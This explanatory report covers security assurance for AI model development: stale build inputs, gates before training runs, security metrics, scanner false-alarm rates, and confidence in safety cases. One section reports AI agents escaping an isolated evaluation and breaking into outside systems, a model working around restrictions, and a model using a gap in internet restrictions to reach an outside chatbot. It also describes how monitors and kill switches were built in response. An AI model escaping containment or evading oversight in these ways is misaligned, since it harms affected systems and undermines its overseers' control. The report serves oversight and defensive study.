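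The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the project's 264 commits before the maintainers added the scripts to the declarations, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards. This is good evidence that the remedy works, but it comes from the project's history and does not establish that the office ever relied on outdated statistics.

The 3.3% figure may not apply to a commercial developer. Public repositories include many student and personal projects, and a commit is not a release. Companies may declare their inputs more carefully than these projects do, or less carefully. Static analysis also misses files that a program finds only while running, which is why Mukhopadhyay and Nalla call their rates lower bounds.

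They also tried to rerun stages flagged as stale, to see whether the output really changed. Of 40 sampled events, only three gave usable results, and the output had changed in one. That project predicted which customers would leave, and someone had added 13 features to a settings file that the stage did not declare. Three events are far too few to estimate a rate. Ten of the other attempts failed when the stage needed a file or package that nobody had declared.

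### Rerunning a sample of checks

A developer can look for undeclared inputs by shadow re-execution, which means rerunning a random share of the reused checks and comparing the new results with the stored ones. If the developer reruns a share ρ and the fault affects n releases, the chance of missing it every time is:

> P(miss) = (1 − ρ)^n

At a rate of 10% over 20 releases, this chance is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Getting it below 5% would take 29 affected releases, and by then customers might have been running badly checked models for years.

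The formula also assumes that rerunning an affected check always exposes the fault. In the hand-checked sample, only 35% of the stale results had plausibly changed. If a rerun exposes the fault 35% of the time, the chance of missing it over 20 releases is (1 − 0.1 × 0.35)^20, or about 49%.

Shadow runs did not repair the public projects well either. In the replay, rerunning 10% of reused stages and declaring each missing input once it was found removed only 22% of the commits with stale reuse, even assuming that every rerun exposes the fault. The figure was low because new undeclared files kept appearing. Switching a project to automatic declarations after its first discrepancy removed 55%, and using them from the start removed 87%. A developer who finds one discrepancy should therefore suspect all of the project's declarations.

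### Gates on training runs

A gate can also come before a training run, which matters when a model could do damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the pauses that followed. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

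The incident was only one reason, as OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's safety policy. At that level, the policy requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

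OpenAI required stronger isolation for any research job that ran code written by a model. It also required a network design in which a single break-in could not give a model access to the internet. Monitoring had to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, used tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Staff reviewed paused jobs one at a time, and on 18 August a significant number involving Astra were still waiting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

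An engineer could check the requirements on isolation and monitoring coverage. The company also said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior", meaning evidence that a model acts as its developers intend. It did not publish which results would have kept the run on hold, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding this requirement was.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives more detail about an earlier and smaller pause, in which the company withdrew internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model worked around restrictions. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones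 they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence about known failures but weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI also evaluated the results itself, although it had an interest in restoring access.

### From alarms to automatic refusal

Under the August rules, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This still relies on staff to act on the alert, and an incident in September exposed the weakness of that approach. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a research model used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert and a reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and it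 continued until someone shut it down about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

During that pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal gate in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

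The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposed contents of the guidelines. Developers should clean the training tasks so that models are not rewarded for cheating, and should use checkpoints from the current run to attack their own isolation systems. They should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a threshold above which the run may not continue. They should also store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. The threshold is the part most like a gate, because a measurement can stop the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the invented developer, which fine-tunes on documents, would have to adapt them. They also do not cover how companies use a model after training.

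By November, OpenAI had turned part of the proposal into software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that authorises research jobs. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. If someone orders the job to stop, the software starts rejecting its requests within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software rejects every request.

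This corrects the fault from September, because stopping a research job no longer depends on the job obeying an instruction. The gate works only if every job has to pass through it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has released no independent test results and no figures on how often the system has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

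The link to a safety case also raises the problem of old evidence again. A case approved for one model in one isolated environment provides little evidence about a more capable checkpoint in a rebuilt environment. For the link to provide much assurance, approval should lapse when the model or the environment changes, as an evidence record does under Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's fourth condition. This is difficult during a training run because the model changes at every step, so the developer would have to decide how much further training, or how large a gain in capability, requires a new review.

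OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places larger gates between three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance. The company said in the document, published on 18 November, that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Who may override a gate

Some overrides are legitimate. Suppose a developer discovers that its online model discloses customers' records. It has a corrected version but needs four more days to finish testing it. Releasing the correction early may be safer than waiting. The developer could permit this through a signed exception that states the missing evidence, the reason, the two people who approved it and its expiry date. The gate would then accept the exception as a special kind of record, and an auditor could count how many the developer had issued.

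A gate can also be overridden less visibly, by changing its rules. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate takes its list of mandatory checks from the current policy, so a manager who can edit the policy can remove a check and release the model without needing an exception. Changes to the policy therefore need at least as much protection as changes to the model.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management makes the final decision to approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees management's decisions. The November document says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group sees all of them.

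Under the September guidelines, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes them, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. They would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives in charge of a run would also answer in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident. The veto is an improvement on advice that leaders can reject, but every reviewer still works for the company and shares its interest in finishing the model.

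OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also covers the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder explains that OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, provided the overall level of risk does not increase. This condition is sensible but hard to test, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met it.

Competition has already weakened one commitment to pause training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that early company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause training in that case. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that Anthropic withdrew from the pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world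 would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals continued.

That argument may be correct, but Anthropic also had rivals when it made the pledge, and a commitment to pause is most useful when pausing has a commercial cost. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence than a pledge because the company delayed its work, though the pauses were short and partial. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both companies were slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

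The invented developer's customers can run their own gate instead of relying on a promise of this kind. Their loading software already rejects any file without a valid signature. It could also require every update to come with a current scan report and test results for the same digest. Then, even if the developer changed its own policy or granted itself an exception, the new model would not load on the customers' machines until the customers agreed.

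## Security metrics

A gate can block a release because a metric is too high or too low, and customers often ask to see these metrics. The common ones fall into four kinds, and people easily mistake any of them for a measure of how secure the developer is.

| Kind | What it measures | What people take it to measure | How to improve it without improving security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of artifacts or threats that have a given control | How well the control protects them | Add easy items to the count |
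| Performance | How quickly staff detect, patch or revoke | How long an attacker would have | Start the clock late or stop it early |
| Attack results | What particular testers achieved, and at what cost | What real attackers could achieve | Hire weak testers or forbid their best routes |
| Outcomes | Incidents that somebody noticed and recorded | Incidents that happened | Look less, or define "incident" narrowly |

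Suppose the invented developer ought to sign 100 files and has signed 98. Its coverage is 98%, but an attacker will choose one of the other two, which may be checkpoints. If the developer then signs and counts 900 old log files, coverage rises to 99.8%, but the same two files are still unsigned. Threat coverage can also overstate security. Tan and colleagues plan to report it for their gate as the share of steps in a set of attack scenarios that trigger at least one policy. A policy can be triggered without stopping anything, for example when it records a missing signature on a file that a reviewer then accepts.

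Time-based metrics depend on when the clock starts. Anthropic closed the contractors' route to its models less than a day after the tip-off but several weeks after the route opened. Average detection times also exclude undetected intrusions. If a developer catches nine intruders after an hour each and misses a tenth, its average is one hour. If better monitoring then reveals the tenth after a year, the average rises to 877 hours, even though the developer's security has improved.

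Attack results usually come from a red team, a group the developer pays to attack its systems. A success gives an upper limit on the cost of a breach. If the team got in for $50,000, an equally skilled attacker should not need to spend more, and someone else may find a cheaper way. A failure shows only that this team did not get in with the time it had and the methods its contract allowed, which often exclude bribery and burglary.

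Outcomes are closest to what customers care about, but a year with no recorded incidents can mean that nobody attacked, that the defences worked, or that a thief left no trace. Staff will probably report fewer incidents if their manager punishes them for each one.

### How long a theft would take

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues limits outbound bandwidth. The time needed to copy the weights at that limit is an unusually clear metric, and a developer can calculate it without staging an attack. Copying the invented developer's 140 gigabytes of weights takes about 39 hours at one megabyte per second and about 162 days at ten kilobytes per second.

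Both figures rest on several assumptions:

- The limit covers every network route out of the weight store, including backup links and administrators' connections.
- The thief needs all 140 gigabytes. Storing the weights at half a byte per parameter would shrink them to 35 gigabytes, which takes under ten hours at the faster rate, at some cost in quality. A thief who downloads the public starting model may need only the differences, which could compress further.
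- Nobody walks out with a drive.
- No other copy is easier to steal, including those held by the two licensed customers.

Even if all of these hold, the limit protects the weights only if the developer notices the copying and stops it before it finishes. A developer that takes three weeks to notice an intruder would lose the file at the faster rate but not at the slower one. Copying time is therefore of little use without detection time, which is harder to know.

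The slower rate also limits how many users the developer can serve at once. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so ten kilobytes per second allows about 2,500 tokens per second in total, enough for 50 users who each receive 50 tokens per second. If the online service shares that connection, the developer will be tempted to raise the limit. A metric in the assurance case should therefore give the current limit, with evidence that somebody has tested it.

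### Alarms when malware is rare

As with backdoor scanners, a file scanner with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A model hub runs it on a million files, of which 100 are malicious. The scanner catches 95 of them and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless files. Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, and at five minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 840 hours to find the 95 malicious files.

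The scanner's accuracy, the share of files it classifies correctly, is 99%, but a scanner that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless here, and a buyer should ask for the detection and false-alarm rates separately.

A second scanner can help or hurt, depending on how the hub combines the results. The table assumes that both scanners have the same error rates and err independently.

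| Rule | Malicious files flagged, out of 100 | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 95 | 9,999 |
| Flag a file if either scanner does | 99.75 on average | About 19,900 |
| Flag a file only if both do | 90.25 on average | About 100 |

Hugging Face uses the more cautious rule of giving a model the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). This rule caught an attack that only one scanner detected, but it also marked harmless models as "Unsafe" if they contained a Lambda layer, a part of a Keras model that can hold custom code.

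The assumption that scanners make mistakes independently failed in the same tests. None of the scanners supported Skops, a less common model format, so all of them missed two malicious Skops models. Hugging Face labelled both models "Safe", when a label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate. Any metric that counts a missing result as a good one can have the same fault.

### Counting malicious models

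The rate of 100 malicious files in a million is close to what researchers have found on a real hub. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) ran a detector called MalHug for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts code from model files without running it, reads the scripts that come with some datasets, and traces what the code would do, such as collecting passwords and sending them to a server. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

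They found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Turning these counts into rates requires a choice of denominator.

| Found | Out of | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 91 models | 705,991 model repositories | 129 |
| 91 models | 572,933 repositories that were not empty | 159 |
| 9 scripts | 176,386 datasets | 51 |
| 9 scripts | 6,578 datasets that had a script | 1,368 |

The rates of 51 and 1,368 are both correct, so people can quote whichever suits them, such as the lower one to make datasets look safe or the higher one to sell a dataset scanner. The higher rate is more useful to someone about to run a dataset's script.

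The counts also contain errors in both directions. Zhao and colleagues had no reliable set of known malicious models to test MalHug against, so nobody knows how many it missed. Some of the 91 it found were harmless demonstrations by security researchers. One account had uploaded ten of the malicious models, so there were fewer attackers than models. The study reports that detections became more frequent in the first half of 2024, but a growing hub would contain more malicious models even if their share stayed the same.

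MalHug's early filtering step shows how false alarms arise. The researchers list 4,639 suspicious uses of functions and model features, 91% of which involved getattr, an ordinary Python function that looks up part of an object by name. They found no malicious use of getattr. A scanner that raised an alarm at every use of it would have produced thousands of false alarms, making the real attacks hard to find.

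*PickleBall* (2025) examined 1,426 repositories with models in pickle, an older format that can run code when loaded. In 219 of them, or 15%, it found "unusual" functions, which a restricted loader refuses to run because they are not on its list of permitted functions. This rate is more than a thousand times MalHug's, but the two do not conflict because they count different things. The 15% is best read as the share of these repositories that a strict loading policy would disrupt.

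*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) looked for models that behave maliciously when they run. It lists at least a dozen whose names describe them as scanner bypasses, none of which Hugging Face's scanner had flagged at the time of the check. The names suggest that people uploaded them to test scanners, perhaps for research. Such models are good evidence of gaps in a scanner, but a detection rate based on them would be a poor estimate of how often the scanner catches ordinary malware, and a count of attacks that included them would partly measure research activity.

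### Adding up ranks

Many assessments combine dozens of judgements into one score. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) gives a careful example. An assessor looks at a project's files and rates each security control from 0 to 3. For limits on how often someone may query a model, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to use. The researchers scored the 15 of the framework's 62 controls that were visible in public code.

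Software then converts the ratings into a feasibility level, also from 0 to 3, for each of 54 attack techniques in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Each technique has core and optional defences. If any core defence is missing, the technique gets a 3, the most feasible level. The summary index multiplies each technique's feasibility by its impact, another rating from 0 to 3, and adds up the results. In the tests, every technique had an impact of 2, so the highest possible index was 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

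The sum can mislead because the levels are only ranks. A technique at level 2 is more feasible than one at level 1, but the rubric doesn't establish that it is twice as feasible, or that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 2 to 3. In the published results, the index was 232 for vLLM, a program that runs language models, and 230 for TorchServe, another such program, after a simulated improvement, so TorchServe looks slightly safer. Both had 25 techniques at level 3, but vLLM had 12 at level 2 and 17 at level 1, while TorchServe had 20 at level 2 and none at level 1. If level 1 were worth half a point instead of one, the order of the levels would be the same, but vLLM would score 215 and TorchServe would still score 230, making vLLM look safer.

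A sum can also improve while the easiest attacks stay as easy as before. In the simulated improvement, Huang and colleagues raised up to eight controls in each of five projects to the top rating. The index for KServe, which also serves models, fell from 198 to 184. The whole drop came from seven techniques moving from level 1 to level 0. Another 19 techniques stayed at level 3, so the change does not hinder an attacker who can choose among them. In all five projects, at least one technique remained at the highest level.

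Huang and colleagues call the index a heuristic, treat it as secondary, and report how many techniques are at each level. Those counts are much more informative, so a customer who receives only the index should ask for them.

The scoring software was also formally verified. A solver ran 302 searches for inputs that would break one of four rules and found none. The rules are that the software always returns a level from 0 to 3, returns a level for every possible set of ratings, applies its conditions in the stated order, and never raises an attack's feasibility level when controls are strengthened. These checks are worthwhile because a scoring program should not penalise improvements.

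The proof does not cover whether the levels correspond to anything attackers experience. Software that assigned level 3 to every technique in every project would pass all four checks. The researchers got a similar result when they tried a stricter policy that required every related control to be strong. All five projects scored 324, both before and after the improvement.

The proof also does not cover the ratings that people enter. When two assessors separately rated 15 controls in two projects, they agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 ratings and were within one level of each other on 29. Seven of the 12 disagreements were about whether a control deserved a 0 or a higher rating, and a 0 can make a core defence count as missing. Huang and colleagues may therefore be too optimistic when they conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results.

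The ratings would also be fairly easy to game. In a separate test, the researchers added an automatic code-scanning workflow to a copy of KServe, and its rating for vulnerability scanning rose from 0 to 3. A project could add the same workflow and dismiss its warnings.

### Whether security can be measured

Some researchers doubt that any of these numbers measures security. Herley argues that nobody can falsify a claim that a security measure is necessary, and the same argument applies to claims that a measure improves security. Suppose somebody says that changing keys every month makes a developer more secure, but a comparison finds no difference in thefts between developers who do this and developers who don't. A defender of the practice could reply that it may be a second layer that matters only when the first one fails, as lifeboats matter only when the ship sinks. Attackers may also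 have found an easier route for now, or thefts may be so rare that the comparison was too small to detect a difference.

Each of these replies can be true, but if one is always available, no result could count against the practice. Herley notes that studying an attack that affects one user in a million each year would take millions of users and several years. Theft of advanced models is even harder to study, because only a handful of companies have their weights.

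A developer can avoid the problem by defining security as whatever the metric measures. In Herley's example, a password that withstands more guesses is "more secure" by definition. That claim can be proved, but it no longer implies that people who use such passwords suffer fewer break-ins. Huang and colleagues' proof that stronger controls never raise feasibility also relies on a definition, because their framework calculates feasibility from the controls.

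Verendel (2009) raised a similar doubt in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, which classified much of the work published between 1981 and 2008 on expressing security in numbers and examined how the methods were tested. For most methods, it was still unclear whether the numbers were valid for systems in real use. Many assumptions came from other fields, such as economics and reliability engineering, and had little evidence behind them in security. Unlike Herley's logical argument, this criticism could be answered with data. The survey is old, but the 2026 framework still does not compare its feasibility levels with real attacks.

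*Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that Verendel set the bar too high by asking whether numbers can correctly represent security as a whole. Numbers cannot correctly represent health as a whole either, yet many aspects of health are worth measuring. This seems right, and the question then becomes which aspects of security can be measured well.

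Relative measures are the easiest to defend. A developer can run two scanners on the same files, or have the same red team attack before and after a change. The conditions are explicit and the result can contradict the developer's claim, as Herley asks of any claim of improvement. However, the result holds only for those files or that team. Verendel's question remains, because the scanner that does better in the test may not do better against next year's attacks.

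Attack cost is also a useful metric, because many attackers have budgets and will choose another target if this one is too expensive. A red team's success gives only an upper limit on that cost, and the limit falls whenever somebody publishes a cheaper technique. Still, a developer who learns that a break-in costs at most $50,000 knows that its security is inadequate if its weights are worth much more.

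Insurers could supply data on many companies, which a single developer lacks. An insurer with thousands of clients could compare losses between those that use a control and those that don't, and it would lose money if it set prices by a useless metric. The comparison is confounded, because companies that adopt one control tend to be more careful in general. It also works best for common and visible losses such as extortion. The quiet copying of a model may never lead to a claim, and there are too few such thefts to base a price on.

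Incident data has the same weakness, but it doesn't have to be limited to disasters. *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017) answers the complaint that experiments in security are impossible by pointing out that structured observation of the world is also evidence. The invented developer may never record a theft of its weights, but it could record every unsigned file its software rejected, every key found where it should not have been, and every alert that nobody answered within an hour. These events are common enough to compare from year to year, provided the developer looks for them equally hard each year.

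## Confidence in a security claim

Counts of rejected files or unanswered alerts describe how a pipeline behaved, but a customer also needs to know how far to trust a conclusion drawn from them. If the conclusion is "the loading software accepts fewer than 1% of altered files", the 1% is separate from how confident somebody is that the conclusion is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* illustrates this with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and has been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% success rate describes how reliable the forecasts are, not how much sunshine to expect.

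Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that connects the two numbers, where P is confidence in the argument:

> overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the hypothetical developer argues that the chance of theft this year is 1 in 1,000, and is 90% sure the argument is sound. If the argument is flawed, the chance is 1 in 5. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the claimed figure. Controls that cut the claimed chance to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the overall risk only to 2.0%, but raising confidence in the argument to 99% would reduce it to 0.3%.

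Confidence in a whole security argument has to account for both chance in the trials and the possibility that the trials tested the wrong thing, which is often the bigger worry. A statistical 95% confidence bound accounts only for chance. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this broader confidence as a subjective probability, meaning an assessor's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

### The rule of three

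Suppose a check fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 30,000 support a claim that it is below 0.01%. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 such series of trials would have no failures. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

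Small tests support only weak security claims. Microsoft's backdoor scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. After a single clean trial, the upper bound would be 95%. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the tester cannot fix the fault and then ignore the failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fix can introduce a new fault, so only another long run without failure gives confidence in the repaired program.

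### The limits of testing

Some critical aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the software, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. It therefore has an even chance of surviving another t hours. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

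Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Removing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

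The rare faults that remain are a particular problem for security. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users can tolerate such a fault, but an attacker who works out which input triggers it can use it immediately.

A good track record adds less confidence than people might expect. For an observer with no prior opinion, n successes in n attempts give an expected success rate of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight secure releases, the probability that the ninth is secure is 90%, provided it resembles the others and somebody would have noticed a failure. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a record like this with clean tests improves confidence, but not dramatically. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends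 statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Testing can support more modest claims when trials are quick. If the customers' software reads all 140 gigabytes of a release at one gigabyte per second for each check, 300 trials take about 12 hours and 30,000 take seven weeks.

### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive, and warn that one cannot predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. An attacker breaks this assumption by searching for an input that makes the program fail and then using only that input.

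Suppose the invented developer sends a customer 300 copies of the model, each with one random byte of the weights changed, and the customer's software rejects them all. By the rule of three, the software misses fewer than 1% of random changes. But suppose a fault makes the software skip the last of the 30 weight files, which holds only the leftover 28 megabytes. A random byte has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being in that file, so the 300 trials have a 94% chance of missing the fault. The 1% bound is true, but an attacker who alters the last file succeeds every time. Thirty trials, each changing a different weight file, would have exposed the fault.

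Random trials work against attackers who can no longer change anything, as when an auditor picks training segments from a sealed record and replays them. They don't work against the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because no feasible number of test inputs would find a trigger.

### Combining sub-claims

Most security claims depend on several sub-claims, and a small doubt about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. If ten independent sub-claims must all hold and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the sub-claims may not be independent, the assessor can only add up the doubts. With ten sub-claims at 99%, the 1% doubts add up to at most 10%, so confidence in the whole claim is at least 90%. With ten at 95%, that minimum falls to 50%.

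*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied both calculations to seven components of an argument that an AI model would not help cyberattackers. To be 95% confident in all seven together, an assessor would need 99.3% confidence in each. The paper questions whether anyone can justify such figures for judgements about future events, and a full safety case has many more components.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two calculations but now reserve them for special cases. They argue that the right formula depends on why an argument has several sub-claims. The table shows their results for three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

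| Relation between the sub-claims | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nothing is known about dependence | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before (90%, then 89%, then 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal and separate share of the risk | 85% |
| All address the same doubts and overlap completely | 90% |
| All address the same doubts by independent means | 99.7% |

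The choice of formula can matter far more than the estimates. Averaging confidence across hazards, weighted by their shares of the risk, looks especially unsafe for security. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, hazards with 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk have confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%, which averages to 90.5%. Those shares may hold for accidents, but an attacker who can choose will target the hazard where confidence is 80%.

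### Ways to grade an argument

A Bayesian network represents dependence explicitly. The assessor draws an arrow from each factor to those it influences and estimates how likely each outcome is under every combination of causes. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the correctness of a program and of the procedure that judges its test results both depend on the specification. Passing the tests raises the estimated chance that the program is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%, so most of the confidence was there before testing. A faulty program would still pass a third of the time, mainly because the judging procedure is poor. Requiring a more testable specification cuts that rate to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby say they invented the probabilities, and they value such networks mostly for exploring what would change the answer.

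Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief unassigned. Suppose a customer's loading log has gaps. The assessor might assign 70% to "the right file loaded" and 10% to "a wrong file loaded", and leave 20% unassigned. Belief that the right file loaded is then 70%, and the plausibility of that claim is 90%, the level belief would reach if all the missing evidence supported it. Unlike a single probability, these two figures distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. Combining several sources is difficult. Dempster's original rule assumes that the sources are independent, and researchers have proposed many alternatives. Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of alternatives as a sign that the matter is unsettled.

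Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only how confident they were, before testing, that the software had no faults. For the remaining probability, it assumes the worst case consistent with the test results. After 300 trials without a failure, an assessor who started 50% sure would put the chance of failure on the next trial at no more than about 1 in 1,100, and one who started 90% sure would put it at no more than about 1 in 7,600. An assessor with no initial confidence that the software was fault-free would get no useful bound. The trials must still resemble real use, so this method also fails against an attacker.

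Some engineers count how many defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, they have eliminated instead of estimating the probability that the claim is true. A score of eight out of ten shows how much work is left, but it does not mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true. One of the two remaining doubts could be enough to defeat the claim, and adding weak objections that are easy to eliminate would raise the score.

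In Assurance 2.0, assessors first examine an argument's logic and defeaters, and they estimate probabilities only if they already consider the argument sound. An argument counts as sound if no credible new information would change its conclusion. This standard is hard to meet in security, where a newly published attack like Spectre can undermine a finished proof.

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) presents a language that lets assessors use vague terms such as "high confidence". Each term is represented as a fuzzy set, to which a value can belong by degrees, and users write the rules for combining the terms. The language has so far been demonstrated on one automotive example. Both words and numbers carry risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently, with disastrous results. Before the Challenger accident, managers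 trusted numerical estimates over engineers' serious worries about the seals.

### The NASA counterexamples

The most thorough criticism of numerical confidence is a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016). Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. They modified the inventors' own examples so that nobody could blame the results on odd settings. Nine methods gave implausible results. Of the other three, two lacked an example they could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for the purpose.

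One Dempster-Shafer method rated the support for an argument that engineers had dealt with all 21 hazards in a system. With decent evidence for every hazard, the rating was 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, and the rating fell only to 0.765. When they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, it fell to 0.079. A security case scored this way could rate highly despite having almost no evidence that one threat had been dealt with, and its score could change because somebody grouped the threats differently.

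In a method based on Bayesian networks, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Another method relied on a questionnaire about who had compiled and checked the list. Two incompetent engineers could get the top score if they worked independently, attended the workshops and had their level of competence on record.

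Graydon and Holloway found little evidence for the methods, only one experiment with 31 master's students and one survey of 21 safety experts. They wanted proof that different assessors get similar results, that equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Without strong evidence of this kind, they saw no justification for using the methods to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

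Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples cannot arise in Assurance 2.0, because assessors would reject an argument with a worthless sub-claim before calculating anything. Their method also multiplies the result by confidence that the list of sub-claims is adequate, so 0.1% confidence in the list of hazards would reduce confidence in safety to below 0.1%. They call the relabelling objection contrived, because splitting a body of evidence should lower confidence in each piece.

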